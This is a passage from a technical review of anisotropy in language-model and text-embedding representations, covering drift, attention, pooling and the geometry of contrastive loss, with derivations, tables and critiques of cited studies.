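They also tested whether drift accounts for the high cosines by correlating each layer's average cosine with the norm of its mean hidden state. They found no significant correlation in several models and concluded that anisotropy does not always come from drift. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a high average cosine always implies a shared mean direction. The norm of the unscaled mean also depends on the length of the hidden states, which varies between layers. The test also seems fragile. In an earlier version of the study, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*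 (2023), the same group interpreted the results for image models in the opposite way, concluding that drift explained the high cosines in convolutional networks but not in transformers.

### An untrained block

To study the architecture without influence from data, Godey and colleagues took a single transformer block with BERT's random starting weights. They fed it 16 sequences of 512 randomly chosen token embeddings and added the same vector b to every embedding. They chose b's direction at random and varied its length to imitate different amounts of drift.

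At every length of b, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. A simple calculation shows how attention can do this. Suppose the inputs have length one and an average cosine of A, and each position attends equally to all others. Every position then receives nearly the same vector, a transformed copy of the mean. If this vector is s times as long as the mean and perpendicular to it, adding it to each input changes the average cosine to

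A′ = A(1 + s²) / (1 + s²A)

With A = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the average rises to 0.56, but with A = 0 it stays at 0. Equal attention can therefore strengthen a direction that all texts already share, but it can't create one. If each text has a different mean, attention makes the positions within a text more alike without making different texts more alike.

The feed-forward part of the block, a small network that processes each position separately, can create a shared direction even when its inputs have none. Its activation function, GELU, shrinks negative values more than positive ones, so its average output is positive even if its inputs average zero. The next weight matrix turns this positive average into a vector that is the same for every token in every text. With BERT's starting weights, the feed-forward outputs of unrelated tokens should have an average cosine of roughly 0.1. Adding these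 outputs to the hidden states, which have much larger norms, reduces the effect to about 0.01 per block, but later blocks can add to it.

The experiment shows that a transformer can make its hidden states somewhat more alike without training or rare tokens. It can't show which part of the block raised the similarity, because the inputs passed through the whole block.

The transformer also lengthened short input vectors and shortened long ones. The length that stayed unchanged was about that of hidden states in a trained BERT. Godey and colleagues suggested that a trained model may settle near this length, but did not pursue the idea.

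### Why a shift can sharpen attention

The added vector also sharpened attention. As b grew longer, the largest attention weights rose and the smallest fell, so each position drew on fewer others. The effect was slight when b was short.

Attention computes two vectors from each hidden state x, a query q = W_Q x + b_Q and a key k = W_K x + b_K. Position i weights position j according to the dot product of its query with j's key, after a softmax over all positions j. Splitting both vectors into their averages, q̄ and k̄, and remainders, q̃ᵢ and k̃ⱼ, gives

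qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + q̃ᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · k̃ⱼ + q̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ

The first two terms are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them, and the average key has no influence on attention. The average query affects attention through q̄ · k̃ⱼ, which raises or lowers the weight of position j for all queries. As b grows, q̄ grows with it, and every position concentrates its attention on the same few keys.

Godey and colleagues show that the raw scores move away from zero as b grows, but much of that movement is probably the term q̄ · k̄, which doesn't affect the weights after the softmax. Their more relevant result is that these weights become sharper. However, a shift sharpens attention in the same way for every position, so it doesn't help different tokens attend to different things.

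### Queries and keys during training

An untrained block can't show whether trained models use this mechanism, so Godey and colleagues tracked the queries and keys in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with published checkpoints from different stages of training. For each attention head, one of several parallel attention units in a layer, they averaged the queries and the keys separately over 128 text samples.

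During training, the two averages lined up in almost all heads, mostly pointing the same way in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each head works in 64 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.125 in absolute value. In one example head, the averages began moving together within the first few steps, while in another they began moving apart only after 8 percent of training. The pattern was similar in MultiBERT models trained from other random starting values.

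Over the same period, attention became sharper in every layer. Godey and colleagues propose that the two changes are linked because training favours sharp attention, which requires large dot products, and aligned averages produce them. The hidden states would then become anisotropic as a side effect.

The measurements show that the average queries and keys align and that attention sharpens, but not that one causes the other. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't shown sharp attention to be impossible without anisotropy. By the algebra above, alignment between q̄ and k̄ can't sharpen attention, because it increases the term that the softmax cancels. A long average query could sharpen it, but the learned bias b_Q can supply one without any shared direction in the hidden states. The opposite order is equally possible, since a drift in the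 hidden states would shift the queries and keys computed from them.

### The nearly isotropic Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024) replied with a counterexample in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. The large models in Pythia, a suite of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, have isotropic embedding spaces. Their published code computes the partition-function ratio and cosine similarity, both of which detect a shared mean.

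Another study by the same French group, *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024), helps reconcile the two results. It measured the average cosine in every layer of the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models. Most layers were anisotropic to some extent at every model size, but in the last layer the average was either very high or close to zero. Among the Pythia models, only those with 160 million parameters or fewer had an anisotropic last layer.

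The two papers with opposing titles therefore describe different parts of the network. Godey and colleagues looked at all layers and counted a model as anisotropic if some layers were. According to *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Machina and Mercer analysed last-layer representations. A large Pythia model can fit both descriptions because it can have a shared direction in its middle layers and almost none at the end. In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues also found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of models that generate text, though they measured it using singular values rather than average cosine.

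Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy of the large models to the final layer normalization, which training has adjusted to make the output more isotropic. Its learned bias can cancel a shared mean completely, and a small gain on a few very large coordinates would have a similar effect. Neither change requires the earlier layers to become more isotropic.

Lopardo and colleagues cite Pythia's isotropy as a sign that models without weight tying may have more uniform representations. But every Pythia model lacks weight tying, including the small ones with anisotropic last layers. Untying is therefore not enough to prevent a shared direction, and something else must explain the difference between small and large Pythia models. Comparing Pythia with GPT-Neo would be more informative about tying, since GPT-Neo's smaller models tie their weights and use the same training data as Pythia.

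The timing in the small models doesn't fit rare-token drift, which should be strongest early in training. Their last-layer anisotropy jumps late, around when their predictions start to get worse. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the Lambada word-prediction test fell from 40.3 percent at its best checkpoint to 38 percent at the end of training. Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the hidden states. They argue that with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions, the output layer can't express the many different probability distributions needed to model language.

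They also suspect that the directions that take over at this point reflect token frequency. This is plausible because a shared component h̄ in the last layer adds a fixed score, h̄ · w(v), to each token v. In a model without an output bias, these scores can make common tokens likely in every context. Token frequency could then produce a shared direction even if no rare token's embedding had drifted.

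### Directions with large gradients

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on how gradients act on weight matrices. They assume that the hidden states around a typical example lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. Such a surface is almost flat near any point. On a circle of radius 1, for instance, moving 0.1 along the curve takes you about 0.1 along the tangent but only 0.005 away from it.

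For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient of W is the product of the error signal and x. Inputs that vary mainly along the tangent therefore change W mainly in tangent directions. If a typical displacement has a small size t, its tangent part is proportional to t and the part away from the surface to t², so updates away from the surface are only about t times as large as tangent updates. The layer then responds more strongly to tangent directions, which concentrates later gradients in those directions even more.

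Token frequency still matters in this account, but frequent tokens matter more than rare ones. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, embeddings of frequent tokens moved less during training, which keeps t small for those tokens. The correlation between log-frequency and average distance from the token's mean position was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, an encoder, it was only about −0.2 for the smaller model and about 0.1 for the larger one.

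Bernas and colleagues tested the account on ten models. They identified the directions in which hidden states varied most in early checkpoints. They then compared the gradient's squared size per dimension in those directions with the same measure in an equal number of perpendicular directions.

| Model, layer input | Ratio early in training | Ratio late in training |
|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-610m, middle layer | 21 | 2.3 |
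| EuroBERT-610m, last layer | 21 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-1B, middle layer | 59 | 22 |
| OLMo-1B, last layer | 66 | 27 |

The large ratios support the theory less than they appear to, because the gradient of W contains the input as a factor. Directions in which the input varies strongly will therefore usually receive larger gradients whether or not the surface is curved. Testing the role of curvature would require comparing directions in which the input has equal variance.

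In a second test, Bernas and colleagues removed the same directions from the gradients and measured IsoScore*, a refined version of IsoScore. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the score rose by 32 percent early in training but fell by 2.5 percent late. They infer that early training produces the anisotropy and later training largely preserves it.

The tests subtract a mean from the hidden states first, and IsoScore* ignores the position of the cloud of states. For text embeddings, this is the more important limitation, because the account may help explain why variance collects in a few directions but doesn't explain why the cloud's centre lies far from the origin.

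Other studies of training need similar care. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions the data occupy, and found that representations in OLMo and Pythia models collapse rapidly at the start of training. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found that larger batches raise effective rank and weaker weight decay lowers it substantially. Differences in geometry between two model families may therefore come from these settings rather than the architecture.

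### Condensation with depth

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, use the term embedding condensation for hidden states that become nearly parallel as they pass through the layers. They ran 100 texts from WikiText-103 through each model and averaged the cosine between hidden states at different positions in the same text. In GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, the average rose sharply with depth. In the much larger GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B, it stayed moderate or rose and then fell.

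Weight tying could contribute to the difference between the Qwen3 models, because the small ones tie their weights and the large ones don't. It can't explain the difference between the GPT-2 models, which all use tying. Liu and colleagues also trained four GPT-2-like models on one billion tokens each, varying only the width of the feed-forward part. The wider models condensed less, so something other than tying or the number of layers must matter.

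In checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, condensation was strongest before training began. Training reduced it and eventually reversed the trend, so that similarity tended to fall with depth. The result before training and the untrained-block experiment both show that random weights alone make hidden states more alike from layer to layer.

However, the measure is a rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine, so it doesn't capture how high the cosine is. A model whose average rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 gets the maximum score of 1, while one that stays at 0.9 shows no trend. Training could therefore reverse the trend and still leave the average cosine high. The measure also compares only pairs of hidden states from the same text. Hidden states can be nearly parallel within each text but point in different directions for different texts, in which case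 the text embeddings would not share a direction.

Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent condensation with an extra term in the training loss:

L_disp = log Σᵢ≠ⱼ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ))

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the hidden states at positions i and j. The term falls as the angles grow, and pairs with small angles contribute most. They weighted the term by 0.1, set τ to 1 and continued training existing models on 200 million tokens. The table gives the average score on ten language tests over three runs.

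| Model | Before | Normal loss | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.8 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.1 | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.7 |

The gains are small but appear in all four models, and the cosines in GPT-2 spread out as intended. Less condensation may not be the only reason for the better scores. Periodically resetting the token embeddings during training, a method designed for another purpose, gave GPT-2 a score of 35.4, not significantly below the result with dispersion loss.

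They also trained a Qwen3-0.6B model from scratch on 156 billion tokens with each loss. The average score across the ten tests rose from 34.8 to 36.0, but only six scores improved. A gain of 7.4 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. Because they did only one run per loss, this is weak evidence that condensation limits what small models can do.

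### The encoder before embedding training

Pretrained encoders usually have a strong shared direction before developers turn them into embedding models. Researchers measured average cosines above 0.9 in two such encoders, XLM-R and DeBERTa. Better treatment of rare tokens or a change such as Coupled Adam might reduce this concentration, but results from the speech models and the untrained block suggest that some of it would remain.

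In encoders with weight tying, part of the shared direction may already be present in the input token vectors. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after fitting a linear map between their token vectors. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. The two versions used somewhat different training data, but the result suggests that a tied encoder's input vectors are shaped mainly for prediction and carry the resulting drift.

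The Pythia result doesn't apply directly to BERT. In Pythia, the final layer normalization belongs to the main network, so its output is available for text embeddings. BERT has an additional small network between its last layer and the token scores, with its own layer normalization, and developers normally discard this network when they build an embedding model. If training had centred the hidden states in that small network, discarding it would also remove the correction. The choice of layer could matter just as much for embedding models built on large text generators, because hidden states taken before the final normalization may still have the shared direction that this step removes.

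## What happens when token vectors are pooled into a sentence vector?

Averaging the hidden states of a text cancels much of what differs between them and keeps what they have in common. A weak shared direction in the hidden states can therefore become a strong one in the text embeddings. The effect is smaller in real models than in the simplest calculation, because the tokens of one text also share a topic, and averaging preserves the topic as well.

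### Three ways to pool

Let h₁, …, h_n be the last-layer hidden states of a text with n tokens. The common ways to turn them into a text embedding e are

mean pooling: e = (h₁ + … + h_n)/n

first-token pooling: e = h₁

last-token pooling: e = h_n

In BERT, every position attends to the whole text, so any hidden state could in principle represent the text. First-token pooling uses the hidden state at the start marker. In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Last-token pooling suits these models because only the last position has access to the whole text.

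The choice of pooling method matters a great deal in a BERT model that has had no embedding training. Researchers usually test this on semantic textual similarity, where people rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the model's cosine similarities, multiplied by 100. In figures reproduced in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li et al., 2020), mean pooling averages 55 over seven datasets, and the [CLS] marker's vector averages 29. Averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore context, score 61.

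Sentence vectors also concentrate when they are taken from the hidden state of a single marker token instead of an average over tokens. The marker is the same token at the same position in every text, so its hidden state always starts from the same vector. This may be why the average cosine similarity between DeBERTa's invoice embeddings was above 0.99 when the marker was used and slightly lower with averaging.

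### Why averaging strengthens a shared component

Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a common mean m, which is the same in all texts, and a deviation d_j:

h_j = m + d_j

The deviations are independent, average to zero and have an expected squared length of s². The average over a text is then

m + (d₁ + … + d_n)/n

The sum of n independent deviations has an expected squared length of ns², because the cross terms average to zero. Dividing the sum by n divides its squared length by n², which leaves s²/n. The averages of two different texts thus have an expected dot product of |m|² and an expected squared length of |m|² + s²/n each, so

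expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²/n)

With |m|² = 0.2 and s² = 0.8, the expected cosine between two single tokens is 0.20. It rises to 0.71 between averages of ten tokens and 0.93 between averages of fifty. Averaging leaves m unchanged but shrinks everything else, so m makes up a larger part of the vector after it is scaled to length one. If m is zero, the expected cosine stays at zero however many tokens are averaged.

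The independence assumption is unrealistic, since tokens in a text about football all deviate from m in a football-related way. Let ρ be the share of s² that belongs to a component common to all tokens of the same text. Averaging leaves this component intact, and the formula becomes

expected cosine ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

| Tokens averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
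| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Even a small correlation between tokens in the same text keeps the cosine between vectors from different texts well below 1, however many tokens are averaged. If half of the tokens' variance around the mean is shared within each text, averaging fifty tokens raises that cosine only from 0.20 to 0.33.

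### How similar are the tokens of one text?

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the hidden states of a text spread around their own average, relative to that average's squared length. Across 1,000 Wikipedia texts, this spread was smaller in GTE-base, an embedding model trained from BERT, than in BERT itself, especially in the later layers.

Calculations by Hara and colleagues suggest that self-attention pulls the tokens of a text together in every layer of both models. In the last layer of GTE-base, the spread already present in the layer's input also has less effect. They suggest that this happens because contrastive training scores only the average of the token vectors, so a model benefits if every token carries information about the whole text, but they do not fully explain it.

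They also developed an index that is high when two texts' hidden states have similar averages but different spreads. The index, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.40 in BERT to 0.03 in E5-base and 0.02 in GTE-base. But it rose from 0.24 in MiniLM to 0.31 in all-MiniLM-L12-v2, so embedding training doesn't always lower it.

When the hidden states of a text are nearly identical, their average is close to each of them, so any shared direction in the text embeddings must already be present in the individual hidden states. GTE-base seems closer to this case than raw BERT, so averaging probably explains less of the concentration in such embedding models than in the encoders they come from.

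### Common words create a common direction

*PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) provides numbers for checking the derivation. It reports the average cosine between the token embeddings of a vocabulary, and between sentences represented by the average of their token embeddings. Neither measurement uses a transformer layer, so attention can't make the tokens of a sentence more alike.

| Model | Two tokens | Two averaged sentences |
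|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Averaging raises the cosine in all three models, as expected, but the increases don't fit the simple formula. To fit it, sentences would have to be about 6 tokens long for the first model, 8 for the second and 55 for the third. The mismatch probably arises because the middle column counts every vocabulary item equally, whereas real sentences use a few tokens over and over.

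Repeated words can give sentence vectors a shared direction even if the token vectors have none. Suppose every token has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and five tokens such as "the" and the comma each make up 4 percent of all text. The mean over running text then has a squared norm of at least 5 × 0.04² = 0.008. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.17 between averages of 25 tokens, although any two different tokens have a cosine of 0. This effect probably explains part of RoBERTa's jump from 0.02 to 0.57.

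### Does token frequency reach the text embedding?

Li and colleagues argued that word frequency distorts BERT's text embeddings, but their direct evidence comes from token embeddings. The 100 most frequent words had an average vector length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group they examined. Rare words also lay farther from their three nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 1.30, compared with 0.77 for the most frequent words. This pattern is consistent with rare tokens drifting during training. Li and colleagues used token embeddings as a stand-in for hidden states because training compares the two directly through dot products.

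It's uncertain how much of this pattern remains after the transformer layers. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) plotted hidden states in two dimensions and found that words of similar frequency form groups. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) also found such groups in multilingual BERT, but rare words were near the origin and frequent words were far from it, the reverse of their arrangement in the English model.

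*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports contrary evidence. It identified a direction that BERT's prediction network uses to favour frequent words, then compared it with the hidden states entering that network. The average absolute cosine was only 0.08, against about 0.03 for random directions. Text embeddings come from these hidden states, so they contain little of this particular frequency signal. Frequency could still affect them along other directions, which would reconcile this result with the plots.

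Li and colleagues also compared the cosines between sentence embeddings with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Edit distance had a rank correlation of −0.50 with BERT's cosines and −0.25 with human similarity ratings. Raw BERT therefore depends too heavily on shared wording, and may rate "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" as very similar. This doesn't show that frequent words are responsible, because the test measures word overlap in general.

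### Leaving frequent tokens out of the average

A more direct test is to drop frequent tokens before averaging. In *ConSERT*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2021) ran complete sentences through BERT but left the most frequent tokens, including the start and end markers, out of the average of its hidden states. Leaving out the 34 most frequent tokens raised the average similarity score from 53.9 to 61.7.

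Yan and colleagues explain the gain by saying that frequent words dominate the average. These words dominate because they occur so often, even though their vectors are shorter than those of rare words, at least among token embeddings.

After contrastive training, dropping the same kind of tokens improved the score by less than 0.3. This fits Hara and colleagues' finding, because leaving out some hidden states makes little difference if they are all close to the text's average.

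Jiang and colleagues removed more kinds of tokens, but they used token embeddings without passing them through the transformer layers. They first removed the 36 most frequent tokens, then also subwords (tokens that continue a word), then tokens with capital letters, and finally punctuation.

| Tokens left out | BERT-base-cased | BERT-base-uncased | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
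| Frequent | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Frequent, subwords | 64.8 | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| Frequent, subwords, capitals | 65.1 | – | 65.1 |
| Frequent, subwords, capitals, punctuation | 66.1 | 63.1 | 67.6 |

The total gains range from 7 to 12 points, enough to overtake averaged GloVe vectors. Removing frequent tokens accounts for most of the gain in RoBERTa, while subwords matter more in the cased BERT model. (The paper elsewhere gives the cased model's starting score as 56.7.)

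These results show that the removed tokens make averages worse, but not that the tokens' vectors are badly placed. Words such as "the" say little about a sentence's topic, and a word that appears in both sentences raises their similarity wherever its vector lies. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, gave tokens random vectors. With suitable weighting and post-processing, these nearly matched embeddings derived from BERT on similarity tests, so a large gain can occur without a flaw in the learned vectors. The list of 36 frequent tokens also includes "woman", "dog" and "playing", which are common in the test sentences but carry meaning.

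RoBERTa's token embeddings have an average cosine of only 0.02, but its averaged sentence vectors have an average cosine of 0.57. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the bias is unrelated to anisotropy because RoBERTa gained the most despite its low token cosine. However, the similarity test uses the sentence vectors, so the vectors it compares did share a direction.

They also trained two BERT-like models that differed only in weight tying. Averages of input embeddings scored 49.4 in the untied model and 45.7 in the tied one, and the untied model's input embeddings were visibly less grouped by frequency. This suggests that weight tying carries some of the frequency pattern from the output vectors into the input embeddings, although they compared only one model of each kind.

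Removing words by hand can leave very little of a short sentence. Jiang and colleagues therefore put each sentence in a template in which it "means" a masked word, and used the hidden state at the masked position as the embedding. Without further training, BERT scored 67.9 with this method and 52.6 with the average of its last layer, which shows that it contains much more information about a sentence's meaning than plain averaging extracts.

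### Longer texts and more varied texts

The same averaging argument applies to whole sentences within a longer text. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text embedding as approximately an average of its sentences' embeddings. If k sentence embeddings of length one have an average cosine of A with one another, the small-sample formula for the mean norm gives their average cosine with the direction of their mean:

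√(1/k + ((k − 1)/k) · A)

When ten sentence vectors of equal length are averaged, their average cosine similarity to the mean is 0.74 if the average similarity between pairs of sentences is 0.5, and 0.44 if it is 0.1. The more varied a text is, the less its embedding resembles its individual sentences. Real models encode a text in one pass and don't average separate sentence embeddings, so Gao and colleagues checked the relationship on groups of ten sentences. Across five models and five collections of text, the rank correlation between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the text embedding ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

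They also prove that averaging each sentence with randomly chosen others brings the vectors of a collection closer together, but the proven effect is tiny. Measured by dot product, the average distance falls by at most (1 − A)/N, where N is the number of sentences in the collection. For 5,000 sentences with A = 0.5, that is 0.0001. Cosine rises much more, almost entirely because averaging shortens the vectors, as in the derivation for tokens. With A = 0.5, averaging ten unrelated sentences should raise the cosine to about 0.91.

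To separate length from variety, Gao and colleagues lengthened every sentence in a collection to two, five and ten sentences in three ways:

- They repeated the same sentence.
- They joined it to the sentences that follow it.
- They joined it to sentences drawn at random from the whole collection.

The main comparisons use ArXiv abstracts and the novel *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. On the ArXiv abstracts, average cosines for single sentences already differed widely across models: 0.77 for e5-large, 0.50 for bge-large, 0.21 for OpenAI's closed model text-embedding-3-large and 0.14 for all-mpnet-base-v2.

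All three ways of lengthening the text made the embeddings more concentrated. Joining random sentences had the strongest effect, followed by joining neighbouring sentences and then repetition. For bge-large on ArXiv, going from one sentence to ten raised the average cosine similarity about three times as much with random sentences as with repetition. The order was the same for e5-large and all-mpnet-base-v2, and for both collections.

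Averaging identical copies should change nothing, so the small rise under repetition needs another explanation. It could occur because self-attention smooths out differences more strongly in longer inputs, an earlier proposal that Gao and colleagues mention.

They summarize a text's variety in a measure called semantic shift, the product of two quantities:

shift = (sum of cosine distances between consecutive sentences) × (average cosine distance between all pairs)

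The measure is zero for repeated sentences and generally highest for random ones, which is consistent with the concentration results. But its first factor is a sum, so it grows with length even if variety stays the same. If every pair of sentences has a distance of 0.5, the shift is 1 for five sentences and 2.25 for ten. The measure therefore doesn't separate variety from length as cleanly as the experiment does.

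### How much of the original retrieval survived?

Gao and colleagues then used 1,000 of the original sentences as search queries. For each query, they compared the nearest results among the original sentences with those among the lengthened passages. The table shows the share of original results that were still returned at ten sentences per passage. The repetition row gives the typical range over three models and both collections, and the other rows are for ArXiv.

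| Passages made from | Top result, bge-large | Top five, bge-large | Top five, e5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 98–100% | about 70–80% | about 70–80% |
| Following sentences | 42% | 28% | 21% |
| Random sentences | 57% | – | 18% |

Repetition almost always preserved the top result, even in e5-large, whose embeddings are already highly concentrated. Joining different sentences did much more harm. Gao and colleagues state that joining random sentences consistently did the most harm, but their own figures for bge-large's top result on ArXiv show more harm from joining a sentence to the ones that follow it.

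The scoring may explain this reversal. Only one passage contains the query sentence when each passage repeats a single sentence, but about ten contain it when each passage has ten different sentences, because each sentence also appears in passages that start elsewhere. The measure seems to count only the passage that starts with the query as the original result, so a search that returns another passage containing the exact query would count as a failure. This is especially likely when passages are made of consecutive sentences, because neighbouring passages share nine of their ten sentences and have nearly the same embedding. The figures therefore probably overstate how much useful retrieval was lost.

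Gao and colleagues conclude that the source of concentration matters more than its amount, and the geometry supports this. A large mean vector can make all cosines high without changing how each text deviates from the mean. Joining ten unrelated sentences into one text also raises the cosines, but it shrinks each sentence's deviation to a tenth of its size and adds the other nine, whose sum is typically three times as long as that shrunken deviation. This makes a single sentence hard to identify from the pooled vector, whatever the average cosine.

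The retrieval experiment supports the conclusion less directly, because joining different sentences increased both mixing and concentration. Centring the embeddings of the joined passages would help to separate the two effects, because it would remove the shared direction without undoing the mixing. If retrieval stayed poor after centring, concentration would not be the main problem.

If mixing is the problem, splitting documents where the topic changes should help more than making embeddings isotropic. Gao and colleagues built a splitter that starts a new passage when semantic shift passes a threshold. On ArXiv abstracts, with about three sentences per passage, the splitter had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1 for matching the real paragraph breaks, compared with 0.25 for fixed-length passages. They did not test whether these passages improve retrieval.

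## Why does contrastive training leave a shared direction in place?

Contrastive training can leave a shared direction in place because the InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between similarity scores, and at a low temperature small differences are enough to make the loss low. In theory, the loss is lowest when the embeddings average to zero, but a model can keep a large shared component while barely raising the loss. If the model ranks some texts wrongly, the component can even lower the loss.

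### Alignment and uniformity

In 2020, Wang and Isola proposed two measures for embeddings from contrastive training. Alignment measures how close the two texts of a matching pair are, and uniformity measures how evenly all embeddings spread over the sphere. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning*, rewrite both in terms of cosine similarity:

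alignment = average of ‖u − v‖² over matching pairs = 2 − 2P

uniformity = log(average of exp(−‖u − v‖²) over unrelated pairs) ≈ 2(A + V − 1)

P is the average cosine of matching pairs, A is the average cosine of unrelated pairs, and V is the variance of the unrelated cosines. Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. If a model gave every text the same vector, both would be 0, which is the best possible alignment but the worst possible uniformity. If V is small, uniformity is about −1.92 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, close to the −2 of an even spread in high dimensions, but only about −0.56 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct.

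Wang and Isola also analysed the loss as the number of non-matching texts grows without limit. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that, in this limit, a single encoder that minimizes the loss achieves both perfect alignment and a uniform spread. A uniform spread has a mean of zero, yet the mean vectors of the E5 models and the original bge-base-en have norms above 0.8.

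### The zero-mean optimum

Lu and Steinerberger found the exact optimum for a finite number of pairs in 2022. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, restate the result and prove that it holds at every temperature. At the optimum, the two texts of each pair have identical embeddings, and any two texts from different pairs have a cosine of −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of pairs. Three pairs form an equilateral triangle with cosines of −1/2, and four form a tetrahedron with cosines of −1/3. The squared length of the sum of the N vectors is

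N + N(N − 1) · (−1/(N − 1)) = 0

so the mean vector is exactly zero.

The proof for N pairs requires at least N − 1 dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, it covers at most 1,025 pairs, whereas the training set for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has more than a billion. For larger N, the best arrangement has no standard form. This gap probably doesn't explain the shared direction, because Wang and Isola's result covers the opposite case, with unlimited texts and a fixed dimension.

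The theorem also assumes that the loss compares every text with every other, while real training compares only the texts in a batch. Lee, Lim and colleagues studied the case where the batches never change. In the simplest example, four pairs form two batches of two. Within each batch, the loss pushes the two pairs to opposite points on the sphere. The two batches can lie along the same line or at right angles, since the loss never compares texts from different batches. The variance of the unrelated cosines is 0.89 in the first arrangement and 0.22 in the second, but the mean embedding is zero in both. Small batches therefore make the cosines more variable without creating a shared direction.

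The remaining assumptions are more likely to matter. The theorem lets the embeddings take any position, but a real encoder has to compute them from the text and starts from pretrained weights. The theorem also treats all texts from different pairs as equally unrelated. In real training data, a passage from another pair may answer a query just as well as the passage the query is paired with, so even a good model will sometimes score the other passage higher.

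### What a shared component costs

A short derivation from the loss formula suggests why training may stop far from the optimum. It is a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not an experimental finding. Suppose every embedding has the same component m along the mean direction μ̂. Because the embedding has length one, it can be written as

e = m μ̂ + √(1 − m²) r

where r is a unit vector perpendicular to μ̂ that differs from text to text. The cosine between two embeddings is then

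cos(e, e′) = m² + (1 − m²) r · r′

InfoNCE divides this cosine by τ and puts it into a softmax. The term m²/τ is the same for every pair, so the softmax cancels it. What remains is r · r′ divided by

τ′ = τ / (1 − m²)

A model with a shared component m and temperature τ therefore has exactly the same loss as a model with no shared component and a higher temperature τ′. With m = 0.85 and τ = 0.01, the effective temperature τ′ is 0.036, which is still low.

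The table shows how much a shared component of 0.85 increases the contrastive loss in a batch of 1,000 pairs, assuming r · r′ is 0.8 for the matching text and 0 for the other 999.

| Temperature | Effective temperature at m = 0.85 | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.036 | practically 0 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.02 | 0.072 | practically 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.0001 | 2.5 |

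Removing the shared component barely lowers the loss at a temperature of 0.01 but lowers it greatly at 0.05. The reduction is larger when competing texts closely resemble the match. For example, with a single competitor at r · r′ = 0.7 and the match at 0.8, removing the component lowers the loss at a temperature of 0.01 from 0.06 to 0.00005.

The gradient has a similar weakness. If sⱼ is the softmax weight of text j, gradient descent moves the query's embedding in the direction

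pᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼ pⱼ

All the vectors pⱼ have the same component m along μ̂, and the weights add up to 1, so the movement along μ̂ is m − m = 0. Adding up the gradients of the output token vectors gave zero for the same reason. The shared component can still shrink indirectly. Because the model scales every embedding to length one, the shared part gets smaller as the part that distinguishes the texts grows.

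This derivation explains why the pressure to remove an existing mean can be weak, but not where the mean comes from. The model may inherit it from the pretrained encoder, since pretrained encoders usually have a strong shared direction already.

### The E5 developers' explanation

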